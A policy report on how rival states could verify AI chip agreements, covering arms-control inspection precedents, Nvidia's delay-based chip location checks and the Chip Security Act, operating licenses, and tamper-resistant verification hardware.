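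In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, according to the Acronym Institute. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had worked on forbidden missiles while the inspectors were away. It is hard to say how much the scandal contributed to the delay, since the Security Council was also divided over sanctions and Iraq had its own reasons for keeping inspectors out.

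In March 1999, a panel reporting to the UN Security Council recommended that the UN employ more of the inspectorate's staff directly, and that the inspectorate have its own source of money and buy new monitoring technology independently. Governments could give the inspectors intelligence, the panel said, but should get none in return. UNMOVIC put its headquarters staff and inspectors on UN contracts. Its chairman, Hans Blix, told Scoblic and Rice in *Anticipating Inspections* that he would dismiss anyone he found working for another agency and that a single official would receive all outside intelligence.

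Even a one-way rule lets a little information flow back. Blix acknowledged that inspectors might have to tell intelligence services what they were interested in, and a good analyst can learn from such requests. If a chip verifier asked the US government for satellite pictures of one Chinese substation, the government would learn that the site might be worth investigating.

UN contracts would not have kept a hidden antenna out of a relay station either. Preventing that requires someone independent to buy, build or examine the equipment. In a chip treaty, the computer that receives the chips' reports would be the equivalent of the relay station, and a verifier that borrowed it from a member state would repeat UNSCOM's mistake.

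UNMOVIC warns that many of its lessons may not carry over, because the Security Council imposed the inspections on Iraq after a war. The United States and China would join a chip treaty by choice, and either could leave if it found an unexpected circuit, so spying would be a worse problem for the treaty.

### Iran and the IAEA

Iran has mostly complained about reports reaching the wrong readers. In the 2021 letter, its ambassador to the IAEA, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote that leaks of confidential information had troubled relations for two decades. He objected to the amount of detail in the director general's reports. He also quoted a 2005 letter in which Iran mentioned the threat of armed attack on its nuclear sites and protested that Western media published restricted reports before the board met.

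IAEA reports do leak. The Associated Press and Reuters had a confidential report on Iran on the day it was dated, November 13, 2026. The agency had sent it to member states, so any of their governments could have passed it on. The leak is evidence that the board's papers are not secure, but not that inspectors gave Iranian secrets to Israel or the United States.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. A second war began on February 28, 2026, with further strikes on the sites. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since the first attacks, though they visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September 2026. That month, the board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog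 urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Without access, the agency no longer knows what has become of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it last located at the bombed sites. It estimates that this uranium, if enriched further, would be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about before the 2025 war, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

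Iran's main stated reason for refusing access is the military threat. Its foreign ministry says Iran is still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and will fulfill its obligations, according to Report's *Iran expects no change in cooperation with IAEA* (2026). On November 15, 2026, Gharibabadi, now a deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He added that the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked.

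That last remark is a guess about motives, but Iran could reasonably worry about an inspection even if it trusted the inspectors completely. A thorough report would describe which halls and machines had survived, which could help an attacker choose what to bomb next, and the United States has a seat on the board that receives the agency's reports.

A chip verifier would face the same difficulty if its members came close to war. To check a data center after a fire or missile strike, it would need to know which halls were still running, and anyone planning another strike would need the same information. A treaty could have the verifier delay its reports or send only a yes or no during a crisis, but the inspecting state would then get less information at the time it was most anxious.

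### What AI proposals take from other fields

Ansari finds parallels with nuclear inspections. AI chips, like nuclear material, have civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce and come from a concentrated supply chain. A chip registry would correspond to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and power monitoring to inspectors' environmental samples. He takes two ideas from the OPCW, the sorting of chemicals by risk and the right to demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

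He also describes where the nuclear comparison fails. Border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, but a smuggled chip gives off nothing unusual. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies, which nobody can do with uranium. The nuclear system also took decades to build.

The IAEA and the OPCW also differ in whom they inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept the IAEA's checks, which exempts the United States and China, the two countries that a chip treaty would most need to bind. Both accept OPCW inspections on the same terms as other members, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for asking each of them to accept inspections that satisfy the other.

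The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, draws its precedents from private companies. Airlines check passenger lists, banks check customers' identities, and cloud companies must provide information that helps keep child abuse material offline. In a similar scheme for AI, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computers would confirm that the developer had given notice before supplying them.

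The comparison with banks works best inside one country. A bank reports to a regulator that can fine it or close it, but a Chinese cloud company would answer to the Chinese government, and the US government would have little reason to trust the company's reports. Ansari also notes that a developer with its own data center has no cloud company to check it, and that a customer can split a training run among several providers, much as money launderers split deposits to stay below a reporting limit. He still sees value in the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty.

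The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers checks built into the hardware particularly attractive when the parties cannot find an auditor they all trust. Experts disagree about whether such checks can work between states. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible.

### Four candidates for AI chips

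The chip's manufacturer, a neutral state, an international agency or a joint American and Chinese body could each do the checking. No such body exists yet for AI chips, so the answers below are judgments about how each would probably work.

| Candidate | Who pays | Who staffs it | Where it sits | Who could coerce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its customers | Its own engineers | The United States for Nvidia, China for Huawei | Its home government |
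| Neutral state | Its taxpayers or the treaty's members | Its officials and hired specialists | Its own territory | Countries it relies on for chips, trade or defense |
| International agency | Member states, with the two rivals probably paying most | International employees, many from the two rivals' industries | A host country acceptable to both | Its largest funders and its employees' home governments |
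| Joint body | Both rivals | Equal numbers from each | Both countries, or a third | Each rival, through its own half of the staff |

The manufacturer would be the quickest to start, because it already has the certificates and approved hashes that any verifier needs, and Nvidia already checks its own GPUs for customers. But the manufacturer is also the easiest candidate to coerce. The US government could order Nvidia to hand over reports from Chinese data centers and forbid it to tell anyone, and the Chinese government could do the same with Huawei. Chipmakers will have to supply information about their own products under any scheme, but neither country is likely to let the other's chipmaker hold its reports.

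A neutral state has courts, police and a counterintelligence service, so it could investigate a leak and jail the person responsible. An international agency usually has to ask a government to do that. But most countries that could play this role also buy their AI chips from American companies. If the US government wanted to see the archive, it could hold up the next shipment of chips without making an open threat. China could use trade in the same way.

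An international agency would be the most convincing to other countries, and it could draw on the OPCW's tested rules. Staffing it would be difficult because few people understand AI chips well enough to notice a clever deception, and many of them have worked for the companies they would inspect. A host could at least raise objections if it were told in advance who would see its data. The agency's governing board would need firmer limits on what it sees than the IAEA's board has, since both rivals would probably sit on it. The board should receive totals and findings, and only as much detail as a suspected violation required.

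A joint body isn't really a third party, because half its staff would work for the rival. The rival could see anything the whole staff could see. This matters less for jobs that don't involve raw data. The commissions that Washington and Moscow set up under their treaties met in secret to discuss disputes, and Ifft considers them generally effective. The joint commission that approved firmware versions could discuss ambiguous results in much the same way.

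Joint control of raw data would require equipment that neither side could open alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centers that the parties build and guard together. These could run sensitive checks without revealing either side's secrets. This would shift much of the trust from the staff to the building and its machines.

Any of the four would be more dangerous to a host if it could shut down chips. Ansari points out that the IAEA cannot switch off a country's reactors remotely. A verifier that could switch off data centers would be worth infiltrating even if it held no records. He reports a proposal to divide this authority among several governments, all or most of which would have to approve certain training runs, but nobody has produced a detailed design.

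A joint commission and an international agency could also divide the work, with the commission writing the rules and the agency carrying out the checks. Most of the raw reports could stay in the host's data center, as some of the OPCW's inspection documents stay at chemical plants. In the example with 10,000 chips, the agency's computer would sit in a sealed room at the site, compare the reports with the approved list and send out the three totals. If the number of silent chips kept growing, inspectors could visit and read the stored reports.

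Under this arrangement, a spy at the agency's headquarters would find little beyond the totals that the inspecting state already had. The host would still have to worry about the computer in the sealed room and the inspectors who could open it. Regardless of its nationality or fairness, a neutral verifier is better for the host than a rival verifier only to the extent that it can keep the data on that computer from the rival.

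## Locating exported AI chips: a disputed case

Remote location checks for AI chips are already spreading, although nobody has set up a neutral verifier. The US government wants to know whether exported chips stay in the countries it has approved, and Nvidia now has software that estimates where its chips are. Nvidia runs the service, and its customers use the results to satisfy American auditors. Supporters describe the method openly, and it reveals little beyond a chip's rough location, but Chinese regulators suspect that it leads to a backdoor.

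Locating exported AI chips is meant to catch smugglers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to the computing power of one or two leading supercomputers. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

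Infobae reports that in October 2026 Nvidia called the known smuggling trivial compared with the computing capacity China already has. That may be true, but a small share of the world's chips can still be enough to train a leading model.

### Measuring distance by delay

The method adds timing to remote attestation. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from the landmark.

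The signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond and has to go out and back, so a chip that replies in t milliseconds is at most 100t kilometers from the server. A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometers. A chip 2,500 kilometers away would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore sends a nonce to one of them and gets a signed reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away. Leaving a relay computer in Johor would not help a smuggler, because the relay would have to send the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. To fake the reply, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's private key and copy it to a machine in Johor.

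These figures assume fiber. A radio link can carry signals at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a 2-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 300 kilometers. Export controls seldom need more precision than that. Mainland China is over 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so any reply within 13 milliseconds would rule out the chip being there, even if the smuggler had a perfectly straight radio link.

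A slow reply proves much less. Signing takes time, cables follow indirect routes and busy networks delay messages. These factors only add delay, so the verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. But if the fastest reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen or in Johor behind a badly routed connection, and someone would have to check in person to find out which.

Satellite navigation would not work as well, because the signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data center's walls. The delay test is also cheap. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A trial on H100s was able to use servers on Google's cloud.

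The landmark's operator learns from each test that a particular chip was running, connected and within a certain distance. Several landmarks narrow the location, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the main bill on the subject, puts the precision at about 50 miles, or 80 kilometers. A signal covers that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so that precision would require a nearby landmark and an accurate allowance for signing time. Records kept over months would also show when chips arrived, moved or went offline.

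The location test does not show which program a chip is running, what data it processes or who is using it. Not knowing the user is the most serious gap for export controls, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips would pass every location test. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close this route by requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

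### The Chip Security Act and the H20

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It also allowed the department to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The requirement covered exports to any foreign country, so it would also have applied to restricted chips that Chinese companies bought with U.S. permission.

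On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to stay within US limits. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of its statement, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator said it had called the meeting to "safeguard the cybersecurity and data security of Chinese users", and pointed to the American lawmakers' demand for tracking. The *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, then called in a commentary for convincing proof that the chips were secure.

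Nvidia answered on August 5 with a blog post in English and Chinese. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes its central claim, that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The Taipei Times (2025) reports that the company also asked US policymakers to give up such ideas, which it called a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors. Nvidia had to reassure Chinese customers that no backdoor existed and persuade American politicians not to require one.

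The accusation about the H20 itself was weak. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* notes that no public evidence supported it. Schneier (2025) quotes the regulator's claim in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, and one reader responded by asking how a GPU would receive a shutdown command when it does not handle its computer's network connection.

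The regulator's claims about what some American politicians wanted were better supported. The bill required the Commerce Department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips worked. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsored it, had told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

### From an option to a requirement

In December 2025, news emerged that Nvidia had built its own location software, which customers could choose whether to install. According to TRT World, the software used the confidential-computing functions of Nvidia's latest GPUs and estimated location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia ran. Nvidia presented the product as a way for data centers to track the health and inventory of their GPUs.

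The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a redrafted version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Asianet Newsable reports that supporters cited the case of three people charged earlier that month with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later said that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

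Pressure on Nvidia grew in November 2026, after news reports linked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a woman whom US officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. Beijing rejects the allegation. On November 30, the day before Huang was due to be questioned by Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its location tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. The Commerce Department's export control bureau uses the tool's records in its audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

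Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a read-only, open-source program on the customer's servers collects measurements and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of GPU, attestation also confirms that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses these measurements and network delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

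Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how the audits will establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company also has not said what happens to a company that refuses.

Congress may soon require some form of check. The Senate has already put the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senior lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed on December 3 to attach the act to the final version. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. As of December 4, it had not, and congressional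 leaders had not released the final text.

### The comparison with the Clipper chip

In its August 2025 post, Nvidia cited as a warning the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed the chip to encrypt communications while letting American intelligence agencies read them. The government encouraged but did not require manufacturers to use it, and few did.

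Clipper also had a technical flaw. A 1994 paper showed that its access system relied on a check value of only 16 bits, so a user could try the 65,536 possible values until a false one passed. The chip would then encrypt messages as usual, but the agency could not read them. The government abandoned the project in 1996.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that the comparison with the Clipper chip fails for three reasons. A delay test needs only a software update, whereas Clipper required new hardware. The location software has no access to what a chip is computing, but Clipper existed to let the government read private messages. Companies would also run the location checks openly, whereas Clipper was a classified program with secret algorithms.

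The difference in what each system exposes is the most important. Someone who abused Clipper's access could have read private conversations. Someone who abused the location test would learn only roughly where a data center was. The group also argues that chip operators routinely record the power use and temperature of each GPU, and that power patterns could reveal when a company trains its models. Compared with that, an estimate accurate to 50 miles is modest. (In practice, customers may not get to choose between the two, since Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia data on the health of their GPUs along with the location data.)

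The contrast between secrecy and openness is less convincing. Clipper's encryption algorithm was secret, but the administration had announced the government's access, and the companies that declined to use Clipper knew about it. Strictly speaking, the access was not a backdoor, since nobody had hidden it. Clipper's failure suggests that customers may refuse access they fully understand if they do not trust whoever will have it.

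Supporters also argue that location checks could make trade freer. If the United States can tell whether chips stay in Malaysia, it has less reason to restrict sales there. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new export rules were "vilifying an entire region", including customers who had already passed background checks.

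### How far the checks could expand

Critics worry more about the requirements that could follow the delay test than about the test itself. The original bill told the Commerce Department to look for additional mechanisms that would serve any national security or foreign policy objective the department considered appropriate. The mechanisms to be studied included "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing. A Chinese company that accepted a location test in 2025 could therefore have faced a demand to report its training runs a few years later.

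Later drafts are narrower. By July 2025, a redraft by the U.S. House of Representatives listed audits and company certifications as alternatives to the delay test. In June 2026, the bill's main sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). This version no longer mentions workload checks or ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. It also drops foreign policy objectives as a reason for adding mechanisms, though the department may still consider them when it varies the requirements by region or company. Nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (to stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

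The wording of this type of clause does not explicitly ban kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes it that way. Congress would not be ordering the department to require a kill switch, but the clause does not plainly forbid the department from requiring one under its other powers, and the same list leaves its other enforcement powers intact. Under the June version, the department must also look for improvements in later years, including "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, and may make them compulsory.

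Supporters also say that the location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of smuggling or tampering, but the June version does not guarantee this. The department could record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could demand this information from anyone involved in selling or distributing the chip. Fleet Intelligence records are already used in government audits.

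Customers would still depend on the vendor even if Congress never added another requirement. Nvidia writes the firmware for its GPUs and will keep updating it. A customer can read the open-source program's code on its servers but cannot inspect the chips' circuits, so Nvidia would struggle to give the proof that the *People's Daily* demanded.

That difficulty doesn't make the Chinese accusation true. A customer could raise the same doubt about any complex chip, with or without location software. Chinese buyers had used Nvidia's chips for years before the bill, but the bill gave them a specific reason to think the next update might contain something the American government had asked for.

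### A verifier on the rival's side

When Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU in Johor, the GPU is the attester, Nvidia is the verifier and the Commerce Department is the relying party. The cloud company that owns the GPU is the host. China, which the system is supposed to keep from getting the chip, has no role in the procedure.

According to Tom's Hardware, US authorities reportedly used a truly covert method, hiding tracking devices in the packaging of some shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. The table compares these trackers with Fleet Intelligence and the exchange of missile telemetry under New START, using the five questions from the older arms control cases.

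| Question | Fleet Intelligence | Hidden trackers | Exchanged telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the host consent, with the same right in return? | The cloud company accepts a condition of doing business; no foreign government gets a matching right | No | Yes, on both counts |
| Does it collect only what the check needs? | No, it also collects data on the GPUs' health | Probably, if it reports only position | Roughly, since the parties negotiated what to share |
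| Can the host inspect what leaves? | Partly, because the program's code is public | No | Yes |
| Who gets the raw data? | Nvidia, whose customers use the records in US audits | US authorities | The other party to the treaty |
| Can it disable the equipment? | It has no known function for this | No | No |

Fleet Intelligence is far more open than a hidden tracker. It differs from the telemetry exchange mainly in who agreed to it and who receives the data. Neither difference depends on whether the test is accurate to 50 miles or 500.

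The cloud company's consent is real but limited. It can refuse to install Fleet Intelligence and look for another supplier, but Transformer notes that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, is still far behind in quality and scale. A company in Johor may see the check much as Rudometkin does, as one more piece of paperwork that comes with a valuable product.

Unlike a party to an arms control treaty, China has made no commitment to verify, since it has not agreed to do without Nvidia's best chips. A location test that worked perfectly would make the United States better at withholding those chips and give China nothing in return. The June 2026 version exempts chips inside the United States, so foreign governments could not use it to learn where American companies keep theirs there. It also targets countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others that the department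 adds.

China's objection to surveillance is easily confused with its objection to the embargo. Locating chips that stay in Malaysia reveals nothing about China, so for those chips its real objection is to the embargo. The Korea Times reports that Beijing has repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. Better privacy protection in the location test would not address the objection to the embargo.

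The objection to surveillance is stronger for chips that Chinese companies buy legally. A register of where those chips are and who uses them would be a partial map of China's AI industry, with intelligence value well beyond enforcing export rules. Such a register would contain little for now. The Standard reports that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centers is close to zero, and Eastland reports that the company has stopped selling the most advanced chip it was still licensed to ship there.

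Beijing's hostility to the test is not good evidence that it is intrusive. A government that benefited from smuggled chips would object to any effective check, even an unintrusive one. China is also trying to expand its own chip production, so it has a commercial reason to make Nvidia's products look unsafe. But a Chinese official who sincerely worried about sabotage could fairly point out that the same American authorities who ask for open location checks have reportedly also hidden trackers in shipments.

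### Licenses to operate

The Chip Security Act would help officials detect diverted chips but would not let them switch those chips off. Foster wants to add that power. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting.

In a simple design, an issuer would sign a license, a short message containing the chip's identity and an expiry date. The firmware would check the signature and date when the chip started and at intervals afterward, and would stop the chip if the license was missing or out of date. The issuer could ask for a recent location test before each renewal. A chip smuggled from Johor to Shenzhen would then stop working when its license expired, without anyone having to find it first.

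This would make smuggling much less attractive, because the buyer would be paying for a chip that would stop working within a few weeks. A thief with the chip's private key might still fake the location test, and someone who could replace the firmware might remove the license check. But both would have to defeat the protection on the chips, which is harder than filling out false shipping papers.

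A missed report would become far more serious for honest owners. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips with 30-day licenses whose expiry dates are spread evenly over the month. If the issuer stopped renewing the licenses, about 333 chips would shut down each day, and all of them would be off within 30 days. The result would be the same whether the issuer suspected smuggling, had suffered a cyberattack or was following orders in a diplomatic dispute. Shorter licenses would stop smuggled chips sooner but leave less time to fix a fault. With one-day licenses, a day's break in communications could shut down every chip in the center.

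A state that hosted such chips would therefore have to consider the risk of a shutdown as well as what the issuer might learn. If the United States controlled renewals, it could shut down a foreign data center simply by not issuing them. This would require no break-in or secret command, and the center's owner could have read the rules in advance.

Licenses would also make it harder for Nvidia to reassure foreign customers. When the Cyberspace Administration of China claimed in July 2025 that the company could disable its chips remotely, Nvidia could reply that the chips had no kill switches. If Congress required operating licenses, Nvidia could no longer give that answer for any chip the law covered.

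## Checking devices that neither rival has to trust alone

Foreign governments have to take Nvidia's word for what Fleet Intelligence does. An agreement between rivals would need verification equipment that neither side had to accept on the other's word. The host would still worry that the device was spying, and the inspecting state would worry that it was sending false reports.

Either side is easy to reassure by letting it build the device. The host could then be sure that no secrets leave, or the inspecting state could believe the readings. Reassuring both at once is harder, partly because whoever handles the device last could swap a part, so each side wants to be last.

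Random selection helps. Suppose the two sides design a device together and the host makes ten copies. The inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take home and pull apart. The host's best plan would be to rig five of the ten. It would then have a 28% chance that the inspectors used a rigged copy and took home a clean one, but a 50% chance that they took home a rigged one and found the alteration. If they took home two copies, the host's best chance of success would fall to 17.5%. (These figures assume that the inspectors' laboratory would notice any alteration.)

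### The information barrier

Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on this problem for decades. One of their tools is the information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. Norway and the United Kingdom began to build one together in 2007, as part of research on how inspectors could confirm that a country was dismantling its nuclear warheads. Inspectors would want to know that a sealed container held plutonium from a warhead, but the host could not show them the full measurement because it might reveal something about the weapon's design.

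*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes the first version, which had a radiation detector and a box of electronics. The detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, and software compared them with the pattern of the material the host had declared. A green light meant the declared material was there, and a red light meant it was missing or there was too little of it. The box then deleted the readings.

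The inspectors saw only a colored light and had no data to check for anything odd, so their confidence had to come from knowing how the box worked. The two countries agreed on a design, and each built a modular prototype from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare and then examine the removed one. Afterward, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret readings.

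The two countries tried the barrier in an exercise in Norway in June 2009, with their roles reversed. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, which was dismantling a bomb, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the bomb moved through the process, and it showed a green light each time. Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations.

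Some of that confidence rested on pretense, because the host supplied all the equipment inside the secure area and the players only pretended to check it for tampering. Some of the seals meant to reveal secret entry started to peel off the painted walls. The host's security also lapsed at times, when the inspectors outnumbered its staff and could have taken measurements without supervision.

A green light also could not show that the object was a bomb, because the software checked only for cobalt. A real version would check for plutonium, and a dishonest host could fill the container with plutonium from somewhere else. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. If the first object is not what the host says, tracking it carefully from then on proves very little. The inspectors asked for documents on the weapon's history, but these would have limited value unless measurements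 supported them.

The organizers deliberately made the relationship between hosts and inspectors more confrontational in a second exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. This time the British were the hosts. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), they insisted on supplying and operating the equipment, but they let the Norwegian inspectors choose seals at random and check each one after the host's staff had attached it. The random choice partly made up for the host's control, although the organizers found the two-step procedure "awkward". The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

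Much of the trouble came from what the hosts withheld rather than from the equipment. They would not explain how the container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal on it would work or whether the hosts could fool the detector. Similarly, inspectors at a data center would learn little from a perfect monitor on one network cable if the host refused to show them where the other cables went.

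The barrier itself improved. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two countries, reports tests on real plutonium at Dounreay, in Scotland, in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. The later version checked whether the ratio of two types of plutonium was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. Its developers wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in code close to the machine's own, to find out which would be easier to check. They still called the result a research tool that would be challenging to use in practice. Convincing both sides that equipment was genuine, and then guarding it against tampering, was slow and elaborate.

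That device was a box with only one detector and two lights, whereas an AI data center can hold tens of thousands of chips, each with billions of transistors.

### A guarantee processor beside each chip

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting something like an information barrier around every AI chip. A sealed enclosure would hold the chip, its memory and a second, simpler "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could check claims about the chip's work. The guarantee processors on thousands of chips could combine their records and sign one statement, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations, without revealing the actual number.

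Petrie and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find an institution that all the major powers would trust as a third party, so the guarantee processor would fill that role. Its design would be public, and experts from any country could examine it. The enclosure would have to withstand attackers with a state's resources. If it detected tampering, it would erase the device's secrets, including the private key that signs its reports.

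Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss who could build the device. An international body might adapt an existing security chip, but companies usually design such chips to resist attackers weaker than a hostile state. The rivals could instead design a new chip together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to hide a subtle weakness in it.

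If the blocs could not work together even that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor, and every message would pass through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would be of little use without a matching one in the other. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They think states could tolerate the extra expense if, for example, security rose from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

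International staff would also watch the factories and randomly pick about one in 1,000 finished devices for detailed testing, which would include imaging some of the circuits. If 1,000 rigged devices had been slipped into production, the testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. The chance would be 95% with 3,000 rigged devices and 0.1% with only one. A secret training project would need many compromised chips, so sampling is more likely to expose it than an attempt to get a powerful model out of the system, for which one chip might be enough.

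Only signed claims would leave the site, and the parties would decide which claims to require. In April 2025, the complete device was still a proposal. Its enclosure may be the hardest part, because physical tamper protection is a less established science than cryptography, and existing products may not be good enough for a treaty. Once a design was ready, factories would have to build it into new chips, and the parties would need other ways to deal with the millions of older chips.

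### Six layers, including spies

Drawing partly on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, so that an agreement would not depend on a single device. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Rivals may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
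| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate total computing, which has to match the declared work | Needs separate trusted computers and unsolved technical research |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
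| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find the results hard to check |

Several layers of verification are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a cheat has a 50% chance of getting past each of three layers. If the failures are unrelated, the cheat will get past all three one time in eight. If all three layers depend on the same chipmaker's honesty, the chance could be close to one in two. A power meter and a whistleblower are unlikely to fail for the same reason, so there is a good argument for using both devices and people.

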